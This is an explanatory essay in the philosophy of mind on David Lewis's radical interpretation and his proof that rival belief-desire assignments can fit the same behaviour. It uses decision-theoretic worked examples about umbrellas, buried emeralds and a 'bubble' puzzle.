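# Does functional role determine what a mind believes and desires? Underdetermination and decision-theoretic interpretation

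## What fixes the content of beliefs and desires

The content of a belief or desire is what a person believes or wants, and how strongly. Nothing in the brain's chemistry labels one state as a belief about snow and another as a wish for coffee, so philosophers of mind ask what gives such states their content. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) imagined an observer who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl but, at the outset, nothing about his mind. These facts include how Karl moves, what light and sound he absorbs, the mass and charge of every particle in him, his whole physical history, and which of these physical events depend on which others. The observer's task is to work out from them what Karl believes and wants.

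Lewis imagined the all-knowing observer only to dramatise his real question, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He did not mean the exercise as a method, and no one could carry it out. He presupposed a weak form of materialism, on which two Karls who are exactly alike physically cannot differ in what they believe, desire or mean. This leaves open how much the physical facts determine. On Lewis's view, if they leave something about Karl's beliefs, desires or meanings undetermined, nothing else determines it.

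A narrower question is whether exactly one account of Karl's mind matches the causal organisation of his inner states and makes his beliefs, desires and behaviour fit together rationally. Lewis (1983) argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that many accounts meet both conditions, some of them absurd. Following his argument requires some vocabulary from decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice.

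### Worlds, credences and desirabilities

A possible world is a complete way things might be, down to the last detail. In some possible worlds it rains on Karl this afternoon, and in others it stays dry. A proposition is a set of possible worlds, so the proposition that it will rain is the set of all the worlds where it does. To believe a proposition, on this picture, is to take the actual world to be somewhere in that set. (Lewis came to think that contents must also capture who and when the thinker is, and that possible individuals should therefore replace possible worlds. He still used worlds when he wanted a simple model.)

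Belief comes in degrees. A credence function, written C, spreads a total of 1 over the possible worlds, and Karl's credence in a proposition is the sum of what falls on the worlds in it. Suppose that before he opens the curtains his credences are these:

| | Rain later | Dry later |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy morning | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Clear morning | 0.06 | 0.64 |

His credence in rain is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. Then he looks out and sees clouds. The rule of conditionalisation requires him to drop the clear-morning worlds and rescale his credences in the rest so that they add up to 1 again. His new credence in rain is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8.

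A desirability function, V, similarly represents Karl's basic desires by giving each world a number for how much he wants it to be actual. Suppose dry worlds without an umbrella score 10, dry worlds with one 8, rainy worlds with one 4, and rainy worlds without one 0. The expected utility of an act is the average desirability of the worlds where Karl does it, weighted by his credences. If he thinks the weather doesn't depend on whether he takes his umbrella, then before he looks outside, taking it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8 and leaving it 0.7 × 10 = 7, so he should leave it. Once he has seen the clouds, taking it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8 and leaving it only 0.2 × 10 = 2, so he should take it.

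An assignment is a pair (C, V) offered as an account of what someone believes and wants. The assignment for Karl has implications for what he will do in the dark and for what he will do after looking at the sky. Such implications connect the assignment to the physical facts.

### States and the roles they occupy

The functional role of a state is its pattern of typical causes and effects. For example, dark clouds typically cause a certain state in Karl, and that state, together with his other states, typically causes him to go to the umbrella stand. Lewis thought that ordinary people have a rich theory of such roles, which philosophers call folk psychology. They know it tacitly, much as they know the grammar of their language. They can tell which explanations of a neighbour's behaviour make sense, though few could write down the principles.

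Lewis turned this into a method in *Reduction of Mind*, a 1994 survey of his views. Folk psychology associates a typical causal role with each mental state. The name of the state means "whatever typically occupies that role", and science has to find the occupant. If a pattern of neural activity occupies the role of pain in human beings, then human pain is that pattern. This is Lewis's functionalism, and it applies to belief and desire as much as to pain.

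Defining beliefs and desires by their roles may seem circular, because the role of a belief involves desires and the role of a desire involves beliefs. Lewis's remedy, borrowed from Frank Ramsey, is to define all the states together, as whichever states jointly stand in the whole network of relations to one another, to sensory stimulation and to behaviour. Each state gets its name from its place in the network. In practice no set of states will match folk psychology perfectly, so Lewis applied the names to states that come close enough.

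The word "typically" allows a state to keep its content even when it misfires in one individual. In a postscript to the Karl paper in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) compared Karl with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in 58Cs generally, and it still counts as such in a machine with a factory fault that makes the state behave oddly. Likewise, Karl might believe that he is a fool because he is in a state that plays the role of that belief in most human beings, even if it doesn't play that role in him. What Karl believes therefore depends a little on other people. Lewis accepted this as a compromise between two intuitions, that a mental state can sometimes misfire and that Karl's mental states depend only on Karl.

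Interpretationism is the view that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be correctly interpretable as having them, where stated constraints define what counts as correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* places Lewis's theory of content under this heading. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, objects that the label suggests that having attitudes is nothing more than showing a pattern of behaviour in response to evidence, which Lewis rejected. Lewis held that beliefs and desires are real inner states that cause behaviour. In *Reduction of Mind*, he held that the content of such a state is whatever would make the best rational sense of the behaviour it typically causes. Elliott seems right about this, but it makes little difference to the problem of rival assignments. If two assignments make equally good sense of everything a state typically does, the fact that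 the state is real and inner does not settle which one is correct.

Lewis assigned content to a person's entire system of beliefs and desires, and left open whether that system divides into separate beliefs. He also meant content in a narrow sense, which leaves out much of what everyday reports of belief convey. In his example, Pierre has heard of a city under the name "Londres" and thinks it pretty, so people can truly report that Pierre believes London is pretty. If Pierre had been just the same inside but had been somewhere that "Londres" was a name for Bristol, the report would have had to mention Bristol, yet nothing that guides his behaviour would have changed. Lewis's narrow content is what stays the same in both cases.

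### Rationalisation and Charity

Functionalism identifies beliefs and desires by their roles, but a functionalist still has to say which contents go with which roles. *Radical Interpretation* lists six principles for doing this. Four of them concern the language of Karl, the person being interpreted, or the way his words express his attitudes. Lewis preferred to settle the attitudes first, treating Karl's speech as more behaviour to explain, and then work out what his words mean. For that first stage he relies on the other two principles.

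Under the Rationalisation Principle, a person's behaviour constrains which beliefs and desires an interpreter should ascribe to them. If Karl's arm goes up, the interpreter should ascribe to him beliefs and desires that make it a good thing for his arm to go up then. In decision-theoretic terms, no other way Karl might have behaved should have a higher expected utility than the way he did behave. "Behaviour" here means bare bodily movement. The movement of Karl's fingers along a certain path counts as behaviour, but his signing a cheque does not, because signing already involves an intention.

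Lewis defended the use of decision theory in an account of what ordinary people mean by "belief". He argued that the theory, minus its frills, only systematises platitudes about wanting and choosing, and that people can share a theory without sharing its jargon. He also did not suppose that anyone fully conforms to it. Elliott collects passages over several decades in which Lewis described the model as an idealisation and folk psychology as a theory of "near-enough" rationality. An interpreter who described Karl as perfectly rational would therefore attribute too much rationality to him.

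Many different combinations of beliefs and desires can rationalise the same action. Suppose Karl picks up his umbrella. Perhaps he wants to stay dry and believes umbrellas keep the rain off. But his action would make just as much sense if he wanted to get soaked and believed umbrellas funnel water down one's neck.

The Principle of Charity is meant to exclude readings like the second. Roughly, it says that an interpretation should have Karl believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire. Lewis thought it more charitable to allow for the life Karl has led than to simply credit him with the interpreter's own opinions. If everyone Karl trusted told him that whales are fish, the interpretation should have him believe it. The improved principle requires a common inductive method, a way of getting from evidence to belief, that would yield roughly the interpreter's beliefs from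 her evidence and roughly Karl's from his. It also requires common basic values that would yield roughly her desires given her beliefs and roughly his given his. The match need only be rough because upbringing alters people's values and habits of inference. For example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel. Lewis answered the objection that this judges Karl by the interpreter's own opinions with a question, whether an opinion she does not hold would serve any better.

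This scheme explains beliefs and desires before it explains the meanings of words, so the problem differs from three better-known puzzles about words. W. V. Quine asked how to divide the meaning of a sentence among its parts, Hilary Putnam asked what the terms of even an ideal theory refer to, and Saul Kripke asked what makes "+" mean addition rather than a rule that agrees with addition only for small numbers. The question about Karl would remain even if every sentence he uttered had a settled meaning for his community, or if he had never spoken.

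Elliott has a good objection to the view, which some of Lewis's critics attribute to him, that Charity and Rationalisation each score an assignment separately and the two scores are then traded off. As the 1974 paper states the principles, Charity concerns the evidence Karl has actually had and Rationalisation concerns what he actually does. But Karl may be afraid of clowns, and so disposed to run if he saw one, even if he never does. Neither principle would take account of that disposition, although it is a large part of what the fear consists in.

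Lewis's later division avoids the trouble. *New Work* has principles of fit, which tie contents to causal roles, and principles of humanity, which favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that life. An assignment fits if, after every possible course of evidence, the agent would behave in a way that the assignment ranks at least as high as any alternative. These possible courses include ones in which Karl meets clowns, though he never actually does. The new division doesn't match the old one neatly. Rationalisation belongs with fit, but Elliott splits Charity, assigning the part about learning from evidence to fit and the part about Karl's starting assumptions and basic values to humanity.

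### Harmless and harmful differences

If several assignments can fit Karl equally well, it matters a great deal how they differ. Lewis compared contents to the numbers people use to keep track of temperatures, a comparison he first drew, according to Elliott, in a 1977 letter to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Some things are hotter than others, by larger or smaller margins, and the numbers mirror those relations. People use the number 80 to represent the temperature of a cup of coffee, but the coffee doesn't represent the number. For Lewis, contents are indices of the same kind, used to code causal facts that are already in place. If one system of beliefs and desires causes more coffee-seeking than another, then, other things equal, it gets an index with a higher V for the worlds where the person has coffee.

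The zero and unit of a temperature scale are arbitrary. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, we multiply by 1.8 and add 32, which changes the numbers but not the temperatures. The same conversion turns Karl's desirabilities of 10, 8, 4 and 0 into 50, 46.4, 39.2 and 32. After he has seen the clouds, taking the umbrella is worth 40.64 and leaving it 35.6, so he still takes it. He would also act as before on any other evidence, because this kind of conversion never changes which act ranks highest. That is why Lewis let the zero and unit of desire be fixed arbitrarily from the start. The difference between the two sets of numbers doesn't show that there is no fact about what Karl wants.

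The assignment on which Karl longs for a soaking puts the worlds in a different order, as if a second thermometer had the iced tea hotter than the coffee. Rivals like that are the ones worth worrying about. Elliott extends the comparison with temperature by likening the principles of humanity to the choice of a unit and zero point, since both pin down a scheme of indices that would otherwise be left open. But people may choose either Celsius or Fahrenheit and be correct, whereas few would accept that the sensible Karl and the soaking-lover are both correct interpretations. Lewis counted the principles of humanity as part of what "belief" and "desire" mean, so an interpretation that breaks them is mistaken about Karl and not merely an awkward choice of scale.

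### Ignorance, underdetermination and indeterminacy

Three claims about Karl are easy to confuse. The first is that nobody has the evidence to say what he believes or wants. Perhaps no record survives of what he wanted for his seventh birthday, though he wanted something definite. This is ignorance, which Lewis's all-knowing observer would not have.

Underdetermination is always relative to a given body of facts and principles. Karl's arm movements and the Rationalisation Principle together underdetermine his desires, because many assignments of desires make sense of the movements. Even the all-knowing observer could not settle his desires using that principle alone, but a further fact or principle may settle them.

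If Karl's attitudes are indeterminate in some respect, then all the facts and correct principles together still allow more than one answer about what he believes or desires, and none of those answers is the true one. Inferring indeterminacy from underdetermination therefore requires the extra premise that no relevant facts or principles have been left out.

Lewis gave a rule for such cases in the 1983 postscript. A scheme of interpretation assigns attitudes to members of Karl's kind on the basis of their total physical states, and the best scheme is automatically the correct one. If several schemes tie for best and yield conflicting attitudes, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent of the conflict. Suppose two schemes tie for best, and one gives him a credence in rain of 0.7 while the other gives him 0.8. There is then no fact about which number is his credence, but he does think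 rain more likely than not, because the schemes agree on that. This cautious way of talking credits Karl only with what the tied schemes share. Lewis also mentioned a more daring option, on which Karl has every attitude that any of the tied schemes gives him.

Lewis accepted a little indeterminacy. Sometimes no assignment of beliefs and desires satisfies every principle perfectly, and several compromises do about equally well, as may happen with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But in 1974 he refused to accept that two different assignments might both satisfy all the true constraints perfectly. If someone proved that the constraints found so far allowed this, he wrote, that would only show that some constraint was still missing. In 1983 he himself proved that the principles of fit allow more than one perfect assignment.

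## Lewis's model of rational fit and the proof that several assignments fit

The interpretation on which Karl longs for a soaking explains one trip to the umbrella stand. But it also implies that he would leave his umbrella at home if he saw other people staying dry under theirs, and the sensible Karl would not. A serious rival interpretation has to fit everything Karl would do on any evidence he might get. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, argued that such rivals exist, because an interpreter's error about Karl's beliefs can compensate for an error about his desires. He proved this for a deliberately oversimplified model of a thinker.

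### The model

In the umbrella example, C gave Karl's credences on one particular morning. In Lewis's model it goes further back, and captures how Karl is disposed to form beliefs as evidence comes in. Anyone who knows C, and knows what Karl has experienced, can work out his credences at any time by conditionalisation. If the proposition E describes a whole stream of evidence, his credence in a world w after that stream is

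C(w | E) = C(w) / C(E)

when w belongs to E, and zero otherwise. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, treats C as the beliefs a thinker has before any experience at all, and assumes for convenience that they rule out no possible stream of evidence.

The desirabilities in V stay the same throughout Karl's life. His desires for particular things still change, because they depend on his credences as well as on V: he wants his umbrella more once he has seen the clouds. After evidence E, the value of a behaviour B is its expected utility, taken over the worlds where he gets E and does B:

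value of B after E = Σ C(w | B and E) × V(w)

where Σ means that one adds up the results for all those worlds.

C and V *rationalise* behaviour B after evidence E if and only if B has at least as high a value after E as any alternative behaviour. C and V *fit* if and only if, for every E that specifies a stream of evidence, E would put Karl into a state that causes behaviour that C and V rationalise after E. This condition covers streams that Karl never receives, such as those in which he meets a clown.

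Lewis mentions several other principles of fit before presenting the model. For example, if round things before the eyes typically cause a certain state, that state is a good candidate for the visual experience of something round. In the model, he builds these principles into the definitions of C and V. By definition, whatever state E puts Karl into consists partly of the credences C(· | E). In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott explains that an interpreter could otherwise ascribe one pair of functions to Karl's state before breakfast and an unrelated pair to his state afterwards, provided that each pair matched his behaviour from then on. Lewis's definitions forbid this, because if breakfast takes Karl from one state to the other, his later credences must be his earlier ones conditionalised on what he experienced at breakfast. A rival assignment must therefore link his states over time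 in this way, as well as predict the right behaviour.

### The proof

Lewis calls two worlds equivalent if they are alike in all of Karl's evidence and all of his behaviour. For example, two worlds are equivalent if they differ only in whether a certain pebble lies on the far side of a distant planet, and the pebble makes no difference to anything Karl ever experiences or does. Each world belongs to exactly one class of equivalent worlds.

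Lewis's proof is only a few sentences long. Elliott and Williams (2016) fill in the steps in *Representational Scepticism*. Both versions assume for simplicity that there are finitely many worlds.

The proof begins with the propositions that matter to fit. Equivalent worlds match in all of Karl's evidence, so if he gets evidence E in one world, he gets it in every equivalent world. E therefore contains all or none of each class, which makes it a union of classes. The same is true of any proposition B about his behaviour, and of the combination of B with E.

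This makes it possible to calculate the value of a behaviour in two stages. Instead of averaging over all the B-worlds at once, one can average within each class and then average the results, weighting each class by its share of the credence in B:

value of B = Σ C(K | B) × V(K)

Here K ranges over the classes in B, and V(K) is the credence-weighted average desirability of the worlds in K. Suppose B contains just two classes, one with a total credence of 0.2 and an average desirability of 5, and the other with a total credence of 0.3 and an average desirability of 10. The value of B is (0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = 8. We can calculate this without knowing how many worlds each class contains or which of them Karl finds likely.

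When Karl conditionalises on E, his credence in the classes outside E drops to zero, and his credence in each world inside E is divided by the same number, C(E). Worlds in the same class inside E therefore keep their relative credences. If one was three times as likely as another, it still is. So the average desirability of the class stays the same, and its total credence is divided by C(E).

If two assignments give every class the same total credence and the same average desirability, they will still match on both after any stream of evidence. They will then also give every behaviour the same value and rank the same behaviour highest, so if one assignment fits, the other does too.

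Swapping both the credence and the desirability of two equivalent worlds turns the first assignment into a second. The swap only reorders the numbers within their class, so the class's total credence and average desirability stay the same. We can repeat this with any number of pairs of equivalent worlds.

The result is perverse only if some of the exchanged worlds are strange, and Lewis thought there were many such worlds. He noted that any decent world is equivalent to "horrendously counterinductive worlds", where the things Karl never observes break all the patterns among the things he does observe, and to worlds where everything out of his sight is horribly nasty. An interpreter can start with a reasonable assignment and move its high credences to the counterinductive worlds, or its high desirabilities to the nasty ones, without any loss of fit.

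Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, states the exchange more generally. Let f map each world w to a world f(w) where Karl has the same evidence and behaves in the same way. The new assignment gives f(w) the credence and desirability that the old one gave w. Weatherson's example pairs worlds where all emeralds are green with worlds where the unobserved emeralds are some other colour. He allows any mapping that preserves evidence and behaviour, but f has to be one-to-one. If it sent two worlds with credences of 0.1 and 0.3 to the same world, that world would need to have both credences.

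Elliott points out that what counts as an option for someone depends partly on what they believe, since nobody chooses to do something they are certain they won't do. Propositions about behaviour are unions of classes, so two assignments that agree on the totals for the classes also agree on Karl's credence in each thing he might do. If his options depend on those credences, he has the same options on both assignments.

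### Karl and the emeralds

Suppose emeralds lie buried on Karl's land. If he digs them up, he will ship the stones, still encased in rock, to a gem cutter abroad, and he will never see or hear of them again. He cares about their colour all the same. A reasonable assignment gives him these credences and desirabilities, shown beside the result of exchanging the numbers within each pair of equivalent worlds:

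| World | Credence | Desirability | Credence after the swap | Desirability after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dig, unseen emeralds green | 0.45 | 10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Dig, not green | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 10 |
| No digging, green | 0.45 | 2 | 0.05 | 2 |
| No digging, not green | 0.05 | 2 | 0.45 | 2 |

The two worlds where Karl digs are equivalent, because he does the same things and has the same experiences in both. So are the two worlds where he doesn't dig. On the original assignment, digging has a value of (0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.5 = 9, and not digging has a value of 2. The swap leaves both values unchanged, since digging now has a value of (0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × 10) / 0.5 = 9. Karl digs either way, but his credence that the emeralds are green falls from 0.9 to 0.1. He originally digs because he is confident that the stones are green and wants the cutter to have green ones, whereas after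 the swap he is confident that they are not green and wants the cutter to have stones of some other colour.

The changed beliefs fit only because the desires change too. If an interpreter swapped the credences and left the desirabilities unchanged, the value of digging would be (0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 0) / 0.5 = 1. Karl would then do better to stay indoors, and his digging would count against the assignment.

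Evidence about the colour of the stones seems likely to expose the swapped assignment, but it doesn't. Suppose a geologist has examined the plot next door and is about to write to Karl. Her letter will say either that the emeralds there are green or that they are not. Each of the four worlds in the table now divides into two, one for each letter. For the worlds where Karl digs, the original credences might be:

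| | Green | Not green |
|---|---|---|
| Letter reports green emeralds next door | 0.445 | 0.005 |
| Letter reports other colours next door | 0.005 | 0.045 |

Suppose the credences for the worlds where he doesn't dig are the same and the desirabilities are unchanged. If the letter reports green emeralds, digging has a value of 4.45 / 0.45, or about 9.9, so he digs. If it reports other colours, digging has a value of 0.05 / 0.05 = 1, which is less than 2, so he doesn't dig.

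Worlds with different letters are not equivalent, so the swap now has to take place separately within each row. It leaves both values for digging unchanged, and on both assignments Karl digs after the first letter and not after the second, but his beliefs move in opposite directions. On the original assignment, news of green emeralds next door raises his credence that his own are green from 0.9 to about 0.99, and news of other colours lowers it to 0.1. On the swapped assignment, news of green emeralds next door lowers it from 0.1 to about 0.01, and news of other colours raises it to 0.9. The swapped Karl learns from experience backwards, but his unusual taste in emeralds compensates exactly, so he acts as the original Karl would after either letter.

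### Rivals that are not swaps

The proof requires only that each class keep its total credence and average desirability, so swapping is just one way to make a rival. Elliott gives the example of a class of three worlds with credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and desirabilities of 3, 6 and 9. The total credence is 0.6, and the average desirability is (0.3 + 1.2 + 2.7) / 0.6 = 7. Elliott then changes the credences to 0.3, 0.3 and 0, which leaves the world that was most likely with no credence, and changes the desirabilities to 7, 7 and 5. The total is still 0.6, and the average is still (2.1 + 2.1 + 0) / 0.6 = 7. Swapping could not produce these numbers, since none of the original worlds had a credence of 0 or a desirability of 7.

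Here is Elliott's class again, with some other ways of filling it in. Every row has a total credence of 0.6 and an average desirability of 7.

| | First world | Second world | Third world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 at 3 | 0.2 at 6 | 0.3 at 9 |
| First and third worlds swapped | 0.3 at 9 | 0.2 at 6 | 0.1 at 3 |
| Elliott's replacement, marked in the text above | 0.3 at 7 | 0.3 at 7 | 0 at 5 |
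| Equal credences | 0.2 at 7 | 0.2 at 7 | 0.2 at 7 |
| All credence on one world | 0.6 at 7 | 0 at any number | 0 at any number |

An assignment has to supply six numbers for these three worlds, but their contribution to Karl's behaviour depends on only two quantities, the class's total and its average. Larger classes give an interpreter more freedom. A class of a thousand worlds needs two thousand numbers, and the proof still holds only those two quantities fixed.

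Concentrating each class's credence on one world can produce more extreme beliefs than swapping can. A swap only rearranges the original credences, so in the four-world emerald example it cannot lower the credence in green below 0.1. Suppose instead that an interpreter gives all 0.5 of the credence in digging to the digging world where the emeralds are not green, which has a desirability of 9, and all 0.5 of the credence in not digging to the other world where they are not green, which has a desirability of 2. Digging still has a value of 9 and not digging a value of 2, but Karl is now certain that the emeralds are not green. Schwarz uses this method in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* to construct an agent who is certain that unobserved emeralds are blue. Other assignments that fit the same choices make the agent certain that they are green, or red, or purple.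 The method works for any hypothesis that is true in at least one world of every class.

Williams also considers leaving credences and desirabilities undefined for anything finer than a whole class. Karl would then have no opinion about the colour of the emeralds, not even an uncertain one, and no preference about it. This isn't strictly an assignment in Lewis's sense, because C has to cover every world. But it gives digging and not digging the same values as the other assignments do, so Karl's behaviour is no evidence that he has any attitude to the colour.

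### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on five premises: that people act on evidential expected utility, that they update by conditionalisation, that their basic desires never change, that some classes contain more than one world, and that C and V need only be coherent. It also assumes that at least one assignment fits Karl perfectly, since otherwise there would be nothing to transform.

Under evidential expected utility, the rule used so far, the value of digging depends only on worlds where Karl digs, so an interpreter can rearrange those worlds independently of the others. Suppose she swaps the two digging worlds in the first emerald table and leaves the other two unchanged. Karl then has a credence in green of 0.1 given that he digs and 0.9 given that he doesn't, so he treats digging as evidence against green. Digging still has a value of 9 and not digging a value of 2. The use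 of the evidential rule is a weak point in the argument, because Lewis preferred causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by unconditional credences, and the proof as it stands does not carry over to that theory.

Under conditionalisation, rival assignments continue to recommend the same behaviour as evidence comes in. Suppose a different rule doubled the credence of the third world in Elliott's class relative to the other two after some piece of evidence. The average desirability would rise from 7 to about 7.7 on the original assignment but stay at 7 on Elliott's replacement, which gives the third world zero credence. The two assignments might then recommend different behaviour. But Karl's evidence is the same in all three worlds, so this rule would favour the third world on some ground other than his experience.

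A more realistic worry is that conditionalisation makes Karl certain of his evidence, when people often get only a glimpse of something. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases. Suppose Karl reads the geologist's letter in bad light and ends up with a credence of 0.8 that it reports green emeralds. Jeffrey's rule averages the credences Karl would have if he were certain of each reading, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Digging then has a value of about 0.8 × 9.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.1 on both the original and the swapped assignment. Williams proves that the two assignments agree in general, provided that the evidence used to sort worlds into classes includes the propositions whose credences experience directly changes.

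That condition allows a possible reply to the argument. Williams imagines someone whose friends tell her that she lives in a counterinductive world, and supposes that hearing this directly sets her credence in that hypothesis to 0.0001. The hypothesis would then be one of her evidence propositions, so counterinductive worlds would no longer be equivalent to ordinary ones and could not be exchanged with them. It seems more natural to say that she directly learns only that her friends have said something odd, and that her low credence in the hypothesis depends on her other beliefs. As Williams says, anyone who resists the argument this way would have to defend a theory of what experience directly changes, and philosophers have not developed such a theory very far.

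The assumption that basic desires never change also affects how many assignments fit. If V changed at random, the model would constrain Karl less, and more assignments would fit. But Elliott describes a way changing desires could help an interpreter. Suppose that people who are confident that their partner loves them come, over time, to care more about how well the partner's life goes. When a relationship begins, two assignments may fit everything a man does. On the reasonable one, he takes time spent together as evidence that he is loved, and on the perverse one he takes it as evidence that he is not. Only the reasonable assignment predicts that he will make more and more sacrifices for his partner as the years pass, so his behaviour could distinguish the two.

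Elliott doubts that people's basic desires change systematically enough to eliminate all the rivals. This is a guess about human psychology, but it seems a fair one. The example depends on a psychological law about a particular belief, that one is loved. A law about only the strength of a belief, and not its content, would apply equally to the reasonable assignment and a swapped one. To rule out perverse beliefs about emeralds this way, an interpreter would need a law linking beliefs about unseen emeralds to later changes in what people want, and there is no obvious candidate.

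Exchanges also require a class with more than one world in it, which means at least two worlds must be alike in all of Karl's evidence and behaviour. The size of the classes depends on what counts as evidence and behaviour. Schwarz considers a theory on which agents can choose any gamble that can be described, including one that is sure to lead to a good outcome if unobserved emeralds are green and to a bad outcome otherwise. If Karl took that gamble and the good outcome followed, a full description of what he had done would settle the colour of the emeralds, so green worlds would no longer share a class with blue ones. But most of what people do, including shipping unopened rocks, leaves open the colour of things they never see.

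The worlds in a class must also differ in some way that can matter to what a person believes or desires. Moving credence from worlds with green emeralds to worlds with blue ones certainly changes what a person thinks. Schwarz contrasts the emeralds with a pair of worlds that differ only in that Alice and Bob have traded places, each taking over all of the other's qualities and relationships. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone's beliefs distinguish between two such worlds. If nobody's do, moving credence from one to the other makes no difference to what a person thinks.

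The last premise is that any probability distribution may serve as C and any set of numbers as V. Without it, the exchange might produce a pair of functions that no one could have as their beliefs and desires. For example, if an interpreter may ascribe only credences on which unseen emeralds probably resemble the ones people have seen, the swapped assignment is ruled out. Lewis rejected this premise as an account of belief and desire, and appealed to his principles of humanity to exclude perverse assignments. He adopted it in the proof to find out how far fit alone could narrow the possible assignments.

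Lewis called his simplifications "dire". The model leaves out people's beliefs about who and where they are, how beliefs and desires cause behaviour as well as justify it, the role of intentions, changes in basic desires, and people's limited ability to reason logically. He conjectured that a reasonable assignment could still be turned into a perverse one if the model included all of this, but he didn't prove it.

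Elliott argues that making the model more realistic will mostly help Lewis, because real people are less coherent than the model and more assignments fit under looser standards of coherence. This is convincing where greater realism means dropping a requirement. If Karl need not have precise credences, an interpreter can ascribe all the precise assignments that fitted before and some vague ones too. The argument is less convincing where realism means adding something, such as intentions or a law about how desires change. A rival assignment then has more to fit, as the case of the loving couple illustrates, and one would have to check in each case whether it can.

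### An upper limit on what fit determines

Lewis showed that fit determines nothing finer than the total credence and average desirability of each class. Elliott warns against concluding that fit determines even these quantities. It may well determine less, because Karl's behavior shows which of his options ranks highest, and many different values can produce the same ranking.

Suppose an interpreter lowers the desirability of digging up green emeralds from 10 to 6 and changes nothing else. Before any letter arrives, the value of digging falls from 9 to 5.4, which is still more than the value of not digging, 2. After a letter that reports green emeralds next door, the value of digging is about 5.9, and Karl digs. After a letter that reports other colours, it is 0.6, and he doesn't. The new assignment matches his behaviour in all three situations, although it gives the digging worlds a different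 average desirability. The two assignments also differ by more than a change of scale, because changing the zero and unit preserves the ratios between differences in desirability. On the original assignment, the difference between digging up green stones and not digging was four times the difference between not digging and digging up the wrong stones. On the new one, it is only twice as large.

More varied evidence could separate these two assignments. The geologist might also send a less definite letter that left Karl with a credence of 0.25 in green. Digging would then have a value of 2.5 on the original assignment and 1.5 on the new one, so we could tell from his response which was wrong. The letter would not distinguish the original assignment from the swapped one, on which his credence in green would be 0.75 and digging would again have a value of 2.5.

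## How far the rival assignments can differ

The emerald swap reverses Karl's opinion about a few stones in a crate. Other swaps can change his opinions about nearly everything he never encounters. Williams calls this the bubble puzzle and introduces it with a story about a seesaw.

Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of his reach. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly up and he can catch them. He hits it, as he would in any similar situation. The obvious explanation is that he believes he lives in an ordinary world, thinks that hitting the seesaw will make him rich there, and would rather be rich than poor. On this explanation, he gives almost no credence to stranger worlds and doesn't care what he has in them.

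On the rival explanation, Karl is almost certain that the world is ordinary for a few hundred miles around him and that there is only void beyond that. He wants to be rich in such a world, and he thinks that hitting the seesaw will make him rich. He wouldn't care whether he was rich or poor in an ordinary world.

Suppose that on the obvious explanation Karl has a credence of 0.98 that his world is ordinary, whether or not he hits the seesaw. Being rich in an ordinary world has a desirability of 10, and every other outcome has a desirability of 0. Hitting the seesaw is worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, and not hitting it is worth 0. On the rival explanation, he has a credence of 0.98 that his world has a void, and only being rich in a world with a void has a desirability of 10. Hitting the seesaw is still worth 9.8, and not hitting it is still worth 0.

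This rival fits everything Karl would do, not just a single action, for which one can almost always invent a strange motive. Any world Karl considers possible has a part that fixes everything he experiences and does there. A second world contains an exact duplicate of that part and nothing else. Karl has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both worlds, so by Lewis's proof an interpreter can swap the credences and desirabilities assigned to them without any loss of fit.

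It might seem that a man who believed in a nearby void would refuse to fly to Australia. But the void begins where Karl's own life stops, and that varies from world to world. If he flies to Australia, the part of the world that fixes his experiences includes the beaches he walks on. The rival Karl therefore expects to find beaches if he goes, and believes that there is no Australia if he stays at home. He treats buying a ticket as excellent evidence that the place exists. This is a bizarre state of mind, but under the evidential rule he buys a ticket in exactly the cases where the ordinary Karl would. (Causal decision theory treats such cases differently, and Williams has another version of the puzzle for it.)

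The void can also lie in the future. Suppose Karl pays for life insurance so that his children will have money after he dies. Nothing that happens after his death affects his experience or behaviour, so another assignment fits equally well. On this assignment, he is confident that everything will vanish when he dies, and he wants a lifetime of paying premiums followed by that ending as much as the ordinary Karl wants his children to be provided for.

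These rivals still agree with the ordinary assignment about what Karl will experience. On each of them, he expects the banknotes to fly up when he hits the seesaw. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, writes that just about any beliefs can be rationalised by adjusting the desires that go with them. That is plausible for one action at a time, but Lewis's proof doesn't establish it for everything a person would do on any evidence. The proof lets an interpreter rearrange Karl's opinions only within a class of equivalent worlds. She can't use it to attribute to him the belief that umbrellas funnel water down his neck, because he would feel the water.

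### What the bubble contains

Williams defines Karl's bubble at a given time as a part of the world that is enough to fix what evidence he receives and what he does at that time. If he is sitting in a windowless room, his bubble at that moment might be the room. His whole bubble combines these parts over his lifetime.

Karl's bubble need not include everything near him. When he handles a rock with an emerald inside it, his evidence may concern only the rock's surface. If so, the emerald's colour lies outside his bubble even though he is holding the rock.

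The size of the bubble depends only on what Karl perceives and does directly, as opposed to what he infers or brings about by doing something else. Suppose he is at home and knows it. He may directly see only a desk and some wallpaper, and infer that he is at home from his background belief that his study looks like this. Similarly, he may prepare for tomorrow's long run by cooking a large bowl of pasta, because he believes the pasta will nourish him. The cooking is then the more direct action. Philosophers disagree about which perceptions and actions count as direct.

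On the most restrictive view, Karl directly perceives only sense-data, the colours, sounds and other qualities present in his experience. He directly does nothing but strive, meaning that he wills his body to move. His bubble then includes only his own mind. A world where he stands in front of a flowering cherry tree is equivalent to one where he is a brain in a vat, receiving the same experiences from a machine. Assignments that fit him equally well may differ on whether he thinks he is in a vat.

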